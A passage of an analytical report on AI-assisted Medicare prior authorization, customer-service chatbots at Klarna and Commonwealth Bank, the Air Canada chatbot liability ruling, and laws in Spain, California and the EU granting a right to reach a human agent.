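On January 29, 2026, four weeks after WISeR launched, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked CMS for records about the pilot under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies but not private insurers. EFF sued for the records in March (EFF, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*). It published about 1,000 pages in September (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*) and more than 800 in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*).

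EFF opposes this use of AI without stronger safeguards, and its summaries stress the failures. But it also posted the source documents, including the companies' contracts, weekly status reports and all 66 of the applications to join the pilot that it obtained.

The status reports show that companies often missed the 72-hour deadline in the first months, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. EFF found that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. For comparison, traditional Medicare refused about 36,000 requests nationwide in an average quarter of fiscal 2024, for all services that then needed approval. One of the two companies, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

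About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it hadn't had time to test it fully with doctors. CMS would not delay the start, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available". Some features were still incomplete in April. Innovaccer would earn nothing under the formula while it approved everything, so it had a strong reason to finish the software.

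Even so, in a March feedback form, doctors and clinic staff in Ohio complained of long waits. One described patients "crying in pain because their procedures are being delayed". Another had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number, which Medicare's claims system must generate before a doctor can bill for an approved service. Because these people chose to respond, their complaints can't show how many patients waited or how much harm the waits did. But they do suggest that a patient can lose weeks of treatment without a denial.

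CMS knew about much of this early on. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the October records include letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. On February 6, it told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Later that month, CMS learned that Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters. Zyter replied that it had joined about a month after the others and that the problems were technical and did not affect its clinical reviews.

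Innovaccer's online portal missed its January opening date and then an extended deadline in February. CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payments. In March, the agency asked Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the company was following the program's guidance. The release contains no written replies from Innovaccer or Virtix.

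Most of these failures are weak evidence that the payment formula corrupted the reviews. A company earns nothing while a request waits in a queue, and late answers lower its quality score, so a rushed launch is the more likely cause. The large number of refusals fits the incentive better, but it could also have arisen because CMS chose services it suspected were overused and doctors were still learning which documents to send. Hanson noted that the letters do not prove that any patient lost necessary care.

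CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan too, because it had missed the 72-hour deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The agency can find a missed deadline by comparing two dates, but someone has to reread the patients' records to learn whether Virtix was right to refuse so many requests. KUOW, a Seattle radio station, made the order public, and *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* called it the agency's first acknowledgment of WISeR's failures. The October records showed that CMS had begun warning companies within weeks of the launch, about nine months before the letters became public.

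That is slow for a patient with a broken vertebra, but it is far quicker than the decade it took for PxDx to become known, and it happened without a leak. The lawsuit has been less useful for understanding the software. EFF asked for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented facts in the companies' AI. As of September, EFF said important questions about these systems remained, while CMS was still releasing documents.

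### The agency's defense and the approval rates

CMS says WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and only checks that doctors follow them. CMS also promises regular audits of whether the companies apply those rules correctly, and counts the results toward their quality scores. The pilot excludes emergency care and any service whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. These are real limits, and if auditors reread refused requests, they could measure wrongful denials directly, which none of the scorecards at Cigna or naviHealth did.

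An internal planning document from June 2025 suggests that the limits may not last. It lists services that CMS could add in later years, including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. For some services, companies would have to decide "on a more urgent or emergent basis". These are only ideas, and CMS has not announced that it will add any of them.

The best-known approval rates come from Texas, where the company initially approved 62% of requests. Human review raised the rate to 84%, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. The Washington Post calculated these figures and EFF cited them in its lawsuit, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). The comparison with Medicare Advantage is weak because WISeR covers only services that CMS already considered suspect.

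The rise from 62% to 84% could mean two different things. If the software approved 62% and clinicians approved another 22% on first review, the human check worked as CMS intended. If the company refused 38% at first, it later reversed 58% of those refusals when doctors resubmitted. The company would earn nothing for the reversed refusals, and the average payment in the example would drop from $452 to about $210 per first refusal. Patients would also have waited through another round of paperwork.

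In June, congressional Democrats wrote to CMS to ask for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The most useful data would be refusals by reason, resubmissions and their results, and the audit findings.

### Fewer procedures in the pilot states

In October 2026, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of WISeR's effects, *Changes in Service Use Following the Introduction of AI-Enabled Prior Authorization in Medicare*, in the medical journal JAMA. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of electronic health records covering more than 300 million patients, to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted services each month. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after it.

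In the pilot states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15% and use of the other targeted services by about 20% relative to other states, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. As a check, Neprash and Barnett looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. Use of those services did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that something else in the pilot states caused the drop.

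The estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison with other states. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. If injections in the pilot states would otherwise have grown by the same 14%, they ended up about 18% below the expected level, close to the study's estimate. Counts of the other targeted services fell by 22% in the pilot states and 4% elsewhere. Services that CMS never included fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere. The study could not distinguish this gap of about 7% from chance, but the gap could mean that causes other than the pilot explain some of the difference in targeted services.

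Patients who cross a state line could also distort the result. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, used to drive two and a half hours every quarter for an epidural. In February, he learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later. He told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for future treatments. If the study counts procedures by the state where they take place, an injection he gets in Kansas instead of Oklahoma would look like one that WISeR prevented.

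The effect also shrank between the first and second quarters of 2026, from a drop of about 21% to 9% for injections and from 21% to 18% for the other services. The companies may have fixed their early problems, or doctors may have learned what to put in a request. Some procedures were probably delayed, which would lower the first quarter's count and raise the second's. Barnett said that if doctors adapt this quickly, the paperwork might make "relatively little change in who gets care".

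The study can't show whether the missing care was necessary. Its data show that a patient didn't get an injection, but deciding whether the patient should have had one requires checking the medical record against Medicare's coverage rules. The count of procedures falls by the same amount whether a doctor decides against an unneeded operation or a patient gives up on a needed one. The study also can't distinguish refusals from delays, or from requests that doctors never made.

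Comparing pilot states with other states also doesn't isolate the effect of AI or the payment formula, because the pilot states received prior authorization, AI-assisted review and payment from savings all at once, and the other states received none of them. Reviewers working without AI for a flat fee might have produced the same drop. Ohio could offer a clue, because any drop there during the months when Innovaccer approved every request would have to come from delay or paperwork. To learn whether automation makes wrongful denials more common, CMS would need to run the same reviews with and without AI, and pay some reviewers a flat fee.

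### What happened when Medicare drug plans required approval

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, 2023) uses a better experiment to study prior authorization for prescription drugs. Medicare assigns many low-income people to a drug plan at random, and the plans require approval for different drugs, so the researchers could compare similar people who faced different requirements.

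When a plan required approval for a drug, people used it 26.8% less. About half of those who no longer took it switched to a related drug, and the other half took nothing for that condition. The requirements reduced drug spending by $96 per person per year and created about $10 in paperwork costs.

The drop is somewhat larger than WISeR's, and the plans achieved it without paying reviewers a share of savings. The drug study also followed people to their next treatment, whereas WISeR's formula counts the full average cost of a refused procedure as saved, even if the patient then has something more expensive. Dorota Gribbin, a New Jersey physician, told KFF Health News about a patient with back pain who ended up in the hospital, at greater expense, before approval for a procedure came through.

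CMS has said it may track this kind of substitution, for example by checking whether surgery or painkiller prescriptions increase among patients whose injections a company refused. It may also monitor emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths. But even with random assignment, the drug study could not include a review of each patient's file to determine whether the half who took nothing had needed the drug.

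### Congress and the accountability office

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have sent the document launching WISeR to Congress for review before it took effect. According to GAO, the document "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies. GAO ruled only on procedure and did not assess whether the companies had wrongly refused care.

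Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, then proposed a resolution to repeal WISeR. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking it up (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*; Hanson).

Opposition to the pilot is broader than that vote suggests. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal spending on WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and the temporary spending law Congress passed instead left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off funding. Democrats, whose House task force on health costs has recommended ending WISeR, take control of both chambers on January 3.

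## AI in customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

When a chatbot fails a customer, the company's records may show only a chat that ended without a human agent, which raises the containment rate. An insurer's records at least show that it refused a treatment.

In this invented example, 1,000 customers open a chat with a company's bot. Of these, 300 reach a human agent and 700 do not, so the containment rate is 70%. But 120 of the 700 give up, and another 100 come back later with the same problem, so the bot solves the problem for 480 customers, or 48%.

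A more careful company might exclude the chats of customers who come back. That would give 60%, which is still too high because it counts the 120 people who gave up and never returned. Suppose a manager makes the option to speak to a person harder to find, and 60 of the 300 customers who used to reach an agent give up instead.

| | Agent easy to reach | Agent hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that end without an agent | 700 | 760 |
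| Customers who give up | 120 | 180 |
| Customers who return with the same problem | 100 | 100 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 76% |
| Contained, with no return | 60% | 66% |
| Problems the bot solves | 48% | 48% |

Both of the company's measures improve by six points, even though the bot is no better and 60 more people get no help. To find this out, the company would have to ask a sample of the people who left whether they got what they needed.

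### Klarna's figures from 2024

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, launched a customer service chatbot built with OpenAI in early 2024. A month later it published results in a press release, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. The bot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the bot did the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. Customers finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna also expected the bot to improve profit by $40 million, according to Fortune (2024).

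Klarna could count the conversations, but it had to calculate the figure of 700 agents. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of 700 agents, while a full-time agent works about 160. The figures are consistent if agents handled nearly four chats at once, if customers spent much of the 11 minutes waiting, if the bot took the easier chats, or if many of the bot's conversations would never have reached an agent.

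The drop from 11 minutes to 2 may also partly reflect easier chats. If the 2 minutes cover only chats the bot finished and the 11 minutes cover everything agents used to handle, some of the improvement comes from leaving the hard cases to people.

The drop in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these figures because it relates to whether customers got their problems solved. Klarna attributed the drop to greater accuracy, but customers giving up could also cause it. In the invented example, repeat contacts would fall by 25% whether the bot solved 25 more problems or 25 of the customers who now return gave up instead.

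### "Lower quality", and what Klarna did next

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and had led to "lower quality", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna was recruiting people again after pausing hiring for more than a year. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know "there will be always a human if you want".

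That is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when an employer rewards savings and can't easily measure care. But it is an executive's judgment and doesn't establish that satisfaction had fallen or repeat inquiries had risen since 2024. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, connected the change to an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the expected return. The survey measured returns to companies, so it is weak evidence of how customers fared.

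Klarna's customers never had to rely on AI alone, because several thousand human agents remained, as heise online's *After AI offensive* pointed out. Accounts often simplify this, as when Information Age, an Australian technology publication, wrote that Klarna had replaced customer service staff with chatbots and then rehired some of them. The new recruits were part of a trial of remote work "in an Uber-type of setup". Klarna planned to keep the chatbot, and Siemiatkowski hoped the remote workers would eventually replace the agents Klarna hired through outside companies.

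Siemiatkowski soon clarified that Klarna was not giving up on AI, according to Floyd March's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025). In June he called human help a "VIP" service, as Davis (2025) reported in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*. That label is hard to reconcile with a promise of a human for anyone who wants one.

By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was again reporting staff equivalents and savings, saying the bot now did the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

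Klarna (2026) reported spending $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. Active consumers grew by 8%, so spending per consumer rose by about 5%. Revenue grew faster than this spending, which fell from about 6.2% of revenue to 5.6%. The increase in spending is consistent with Klarna putting more money into human support, but the figure also covers other operations. The results contain no figures on the chatbot, customer satisfaction or repeat inquiries, so they can't show whether service quality recovered.

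Klarna says it measures its progress in "transaction margin dollars", which is revenue minus costs such as payment processing, credit losses and funding. This measure excludes customer service costs, so cutting them would raise Klarna's operating profit but not its transaction margin dollars.

### Commonwealth Bank and the 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest bank, introduced an AI "voice bot" on its customer inquiries line in June 2025. The bot asks callers what they need and passes them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said the bot made it easier and faster to get help and left staff free for complex questions.

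In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 it planned to replace with the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The other cuts included staff who answer customers' online messages. The union complained in *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* that the bank was also doing this work in India and advertising more roles there.

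The bank justified the 45 job cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, a figure reported in Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. That reduction seems too small to justify cutting so many jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week work a total of 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. Even if staff spent only half their time on calls, each call would have to average more than 25 minutes. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, or had other reasons for the cuts.

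Staff, however, told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to disclose call volumes.

Both accounts of the calls could be true. Suppose the bank used to get 50,000 calls a week and now gets 55,000, of which the bot handles 2,000. Staff then answer 3,000 more calls than before, but 2,000 fewer than they would without the bot. To decide how many staff it needed, the bank had to know how many calls still reached people and how long those calls took.

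Commonwealth Bank reversed the job cuts in August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant". It apologized to the 45 affected employees, who could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment. The bank also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), a summary of a newspaper report. The union's account, *WIN: CBA backflips on customer service job cuts*, adds that management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

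Calls may have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot, so none of this shows that it worked badly. But even a bot that works well can reduce staff work by less than its containment rate. If 600 of the 1,000 customers in the earlier example have problems that take an agent 4 minutes and 400 have problems that take 12, staff need 7,200 minutes without a bot. Suppose the bot solves 480 of the easy problems and the other 120 customers give up. The 400 customers with hard problems all reach an agent, 300 of them immediately and 100 when they return. Staff then need 4,800 minutes, so the bot has reduced their work by only a third, despite a containment rate of 70%. A fifth of that saving comes from customers who gave up.

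Average handle time also rises, from 7.2 minutes to 12, although no agent has slowed down. If managers keep the old target, agents will have to rush the customers with the hardest problems. A company that compares handle times before and after introducing a bot could wrongly conclude that its agents have become less efficient.

The union got the decision reversed about two months after the bot launched, whereas PxDx took roughly ten years to become public. Bank staff could see the problem because they were answering the calls, and their union could take it to a tribunal. But they were defending jobs, so if the bot had reduced the number of calls while giving callers wrong answers, staff would have had less to complain about and might not have known about the wrong answers.

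The bank kept cutting jobs after the reversal. It is expected to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). Many of these cuts may have little to do with bots. Henderson (2026) reported that automation directly affected six positions in one round of around 120 cuts.

### AI that helps an agent

Some of the best evidence that AI can improve customer service comes from software that advises human agents. In the 2025 journal article *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave an AI assistant to roughly 5,200 support agents. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

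Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023); the gain is 15% in the journal version. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, while the most experienced gained little. According to the summary in *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), customer sentiment also improved and fewer agents quit. Customers asked for a manager less often, and the other results suggest that better service is a more likely explanation than managers being made harder to reach.

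*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool in a randomized trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. They handled returns, refunds and other order problems in about 2.6 million chats. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, and the agent could send the text, edit it or ignore it. On average, agents used it in about a fifth of chats.

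Agents with access to the tool identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster and finished chats 1.1% sooner. Their average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and the share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. But the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, about 38%, did not change significantly.

One reason the outcome stayed the same may be that Alibaba didn't change what agents were allowed to do. If the rules prevent an agent from granting a refund, the customer won't get one even if the explanation is faster and more pleasant. The trial therefore casts doubt on satisfaction ratings as evidence that service works, including Klarna's claim that customers rated its bot as highly as its agents. Only about 15% of Alibaba's customers left a rating. Ni and colleagues also conclude that a better interaction is worth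 something even when the outcome is the same, which is fair, since customers typed less and sent fewer photos.

The averages hide a large difference between agents. Among the fifth of agents who had scored lowest beforehand, access to the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points, dissatisfaction rose by 7 percentage points, and slightly more customers came back. These top agents used the tool less than others, so the researchers doubt that they trusted it too much. Among them, using the tool was associated with more time in other customers' chats and slower replies. The researchers suspect that the tool disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once, though they call this evidence suggestive.

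On average, speed and ratings improved while the less visible failure stayed as common as before, so the result isn't amplification by this report's definition. The customers of the best agents did worse, which a manager who looked only at the average would miss.

These results don't carry over to a bot that works alone, because its mistakes go straight to the customer with no agent to discard them. When AI only assists an agent, the customer is still in touch with a person, so the assistant's scores can't be inflated by customers giving up. Alibaba also has a chatbot that customers deal with first, and they can move to an agent if it doesn't solve the problem. The trial began after that handover, so it leaves out everyone who quit while talking to the chatbot. A fair test of full automation would have to assign customers at random to a bot or a person and follow up with all of them, including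 those who left.

### Customers who can leave, and customers who can't

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to declining quality by leaving or by staying and complaining. Klarna risks losing customers because a shopper can usually pay with a card instead. Siemiatkowski promised customers access to a human partly to protect the brand.

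But the threat of losing customers can be weak when each customer is worth little. Suppose the bot in the invented example saves $4 on each of the 600 customers who never reach an agent, or $2,400 in total. It fails 220 people, and each failure raises a customer's chance of leaving by 5 percentage points, so the company loses 11 more customers. Klarna earns a transaction margin of about $15 a year per active consumer, at the rate of its second quarter of 2026. A company with that margin would have to lose more than 14 years of business from each of the 11 before the bot cost it money. A bad reputation could cost far more, but a company growing by 8% a year might not notice 11 departures.

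Customers can also stay for years in an arrangement that harms them. In December 2025, Commonwealth Bank refunded $93 million after charging low-income customers excessive fees, The Queenslander reported. These customers were free to change banks, but it took a regulator to fix the problem. In July 2026, Australia's consumer watchdog ordered the bank to move about 1.5 million customers to accounts with low or no fees.

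Patients have even less chance to leave a health insurer. An employer usually chooses the insurer, and a patient whose nursing home coverage ends on Friday can't switch plans by Monday. An insurer that gets a fixed amount per member may even save money when someone who needs expensive care leaves, although Medicare reduces that incentive by paying more for sicker members.

When customers can't leave, the agents who hear the same complaint many times a day are often the people most likely to notice a pattern. If a bot handles the whole conversation, no agent hears the complaint. Software can still score the transcript, but when a customer accepts a false answer, as one did from Air Canada's chatbot, the conversation may be short and polite and look like a success.

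## The Air Canada chatbot ruling and the right to reach a person

On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the discount "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Air Canada doesn't give the discount after the trip, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page that explained this, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

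Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare and applied for the discount on November 17. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. Air Canada still refused the refund, so Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia.

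### Who is responsible for what a chatbot tells a customer

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as claiming, in effect, that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the bot was part of the airline's website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or in a chat.

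The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that cause someone a loss. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. **Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.** It did, because Moffatt was its customer.
2. **The statement was untrue or misleading.** The airline's own bereavement page contradicted it.
3. **Air Canada was negligent.** Rivers found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the bot was accurate.
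4. **Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.** Air Canada said the correct information was elsewhere on its site, but couldn't explain why customers should check one part of the site against another.
5. **Relying on it caused a loss.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

An Air Canada agent had told Moffatt by phone that the discounted fare would be about $380 each way. The airline offered no other figure, so Rivers used that one, added taxes and fees, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars. Interest and the $125 tribunal fee brought the total to $812.02. The award seems to be $10 too low, because the two fares listed in the ruling add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 that Rivers used.

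Lawyers disagreed about how much the case matters. Sookman (2024) called it both a milestone and an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem "rather superficially", and Business Law Today pointed out that the tribunal is not a court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, saying its contract terms protected it but never giving the tribunal a copy. A company that produced such terms, or put a clear warning beside its chatbot, would be harder to beat.

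Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so a language model may have invented the answer or a person may have written it. The difference could matter in a later case, because a company can proofread a fixed list of answers but not every answer a language model might give. The tribunal didn't say how much testing would count as reasonable care.

### What Moffatt had that most customers lack

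Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement, and the loss was easy to calculate from two tickets and a phone quote. The tribunal charged $125 and didn't require a lawyer. The process still took 15 months from the first refund request.

The award also did little to punish the airline. Honoring the chatbot's promise would have cost Air Canada about $651, and losing the case cost it $812. At those amounts, a company that misled many customers would save money by refusing all of them unless more than about 80% took it to a tribunal and won. This calculation leaves out staff time and bad publicity, which probably cost Air Canada far more than $812.

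Moffatt also discovered the mistake only because the bot had overstated what the airline offered, and an employee refused the money when Moffatt asked for it. If the bot had wrongly said that no discount existed, a customer who believed it would have paid full fare and never applied, so nobody at the airline would have had a reason to correct the bot. A health insurer's bot that wrongly says a plan doesn't cover a scan could likewise keep a patient from requesting it, and the insurer would have no denial on record for anyone to appeal.

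A customer who gives up on a chatbot has even less to base a complaint on. The bot may not have said anything false, and the customer has lost an hour rather than money. The company may count the chat as "contained", meaning handled without a human agent. If the conversation was by phone, probably only the company has a recording.

### Cursor's invented policy

Customers exposed a similar mistake much faster in 2025. Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, was logging users out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI bot named "Sam" replied by email that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, Fortune reported. The policy didn't exist, but the email described its limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature", according to eWeek.

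The user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, where other customers took the email as official and several said they were canceling. Three hours later, a Cursor representative replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that the email was "an incorrect response from an AI support bot", according to dev.ua. Michael Truell, a co-founder, later apologized.

No tribunal could have worked that quickly, but Cursor's customers had unusual advantages. Many of them had the same problem in the same week, they already used the same public forums, and the supposed policy affected anyone with two computers. They could also cancel easily, which gave the company a reason to respond. A false answer about one person's refund or one patient's coverage would be unlikely to attract as much attention.

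### From bank "doom loops" to a legal right

A right to reach a human agent could help people who have no screenshot and no provable loss. US regulators considered one for banking. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects bank customers, estimated that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot the year before. It warned that these bots could give wrong answers and leave people stuck in loops with no way to reach a person. It also warned that a bank could break the law if its bot failed to recognize that a customer was disputing a charge.

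In August 2024 the Biden administration took up the complaint about "doom loops", and the CFPB planned a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but never issued it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far. Those efforts include a bill two US senators proposed in 2025 that would require call center agents to disclose where they are and whether they are AI, and to transfer customers to a US call center on request.

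### Spain's three-minute rule

Spain has gone further with a customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), that lets the companies it covers use AI but requires them to provide a trained person whenever a customer asks for one. The law took effect on December 28, 2025, and covers basic services such as water, energy, transport and mail, whatever the company's size. It also covers other consumer businesses with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual sales or more than €43 million in assets. Banks and phone companies mainly follow their own sector's rules, and the new law's audits and penalties do not apply to banks.

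According to *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a summary by the certification firm Kiwa, companies must answer at least 95% of calls "on average" in under three minutes. They have 15 working days to resolve a complaint, or five if it concerns a wrongful charge. Accredited outside auditors must check the companies' figures every year.

Most companies are probably still preparing. The law's preamble mentions a six-month transition, but the law firm Monlex (2026) says the transitional provision allows 12 months, until December 28, 2026. Monlex also advises companies to let callers switch from a bot to a person at any point in the call.

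### California's fifteen minutes

California's Right to Human Customer Service Act, or AB 1609, was originally stricter. The January 2026 version required a live person within five minutes of a request, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), its legislative sponsor. Business groups led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected to "arbitrary time clocks". The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the limits too rigid and said gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's goals.

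By June, according to the Senate committee, the bill required a company only to make a "good faith effort" to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to schedule a call within one business day. After that, the company had to try to keep any single hold under 15 minutes and all holds together under an hour. A company acts in good faith if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to meet these targets. The bill also bars companies from presenting a chatbot as human. A 2018 California law banned such deception only when someone used it to sell something or influence a vote.

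Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28, as reported in *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer stuck with a bot can complain to them but can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Fines could add up quickly if every customer left waiting counts as a violation, but if a year of bad service counts as one, the first fine would be at most 0.001% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The committee's summary doesn't mention any duty to publish waiting times or have them audited, so prosecutors may have to rely on complaints and on records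 they demand from companies.

The Communications Workers of America, a union that sponsored the bill, has an interest in call center jobs, as the Australian union did at Commonwealth Bank. But the bill was popular well beyond the union. Zbur called it "probably the most popular bill that I had last cycle".

### The European Union's proposal

Companies in the European Union are not allowed to make a chatbot their only means of contact, but customers have had no right to demand a person that applies in every industry, according to Inside Privacy. In 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, asked the public about problems including customer service chatbots, Lewis Silkin (2025) reported.

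On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, welcomed the proposed right to a human contact person, according to APA-OTS's *SPÖ-Grossmann* (2026). The Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the act enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For certain infringements that affect many EU countries, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual sales, a much larger penalty than California's $5,000.

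### Can companies game a waiting-time rule?

A legal limit on waiting times gives companies another metric to meet, and the wording of the Spanish standard, "95% on average", is ambiguous enough that a company could claim to meet it while many callers wait much longer than three minutes. Suppose a company gets 1,000 calls and answers 700 after 30 seconds, 250 after nine minutes and the last 50 even later. The fastest 950 callers wait 2.7 minutes on average, so the company passes if the three-minute limit applies to their average. If the limit applies to each call, the company fails, because it answered only 70% of calls within three minutes instead of the required 95%.

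Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026) explains that a company has answered a call once the caller can give the reason for it and ask for personal attention. A phone bot could arguably do that in five seconds, with the wait for a person starting afterwards. The yearly audit might not catch this, since the auditors check whether the published measurements are reliable and accurate, and the five-second figure would be accurate even though it leaves out the wait for a person. Spanish regulators could close this gap by requiring that the three minutes run until a person picks up.

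In California, the easiest way to comply with the law may be to schedule calls. In an invented example, 1,000 customers ask for a person, and agents solve 80% of the problems that reach them. Before the law, 400 of the customers wait more than 15 minutes, and 50 of those 400 hang up. After the law, one company hires enough agents to answer everyone in time. Another offers the 400 a call the next business day, and 100 of them miss it.

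| | Before the law | Company hires agents | Company schedules calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled as the law requires | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Customers who never speak to an agent | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Problems solved | 760 | 800 | 720 |

Both companies comply fully, but the second solves fewer problems than before. The outcome depends on how many people miss the call. If only 10 did, the second company would solve 792 problems, and its customers would spend less time on hold. A Slashdot commenter predicted that companies would schedule a call for the next day and then claim the customer didn't pick up.

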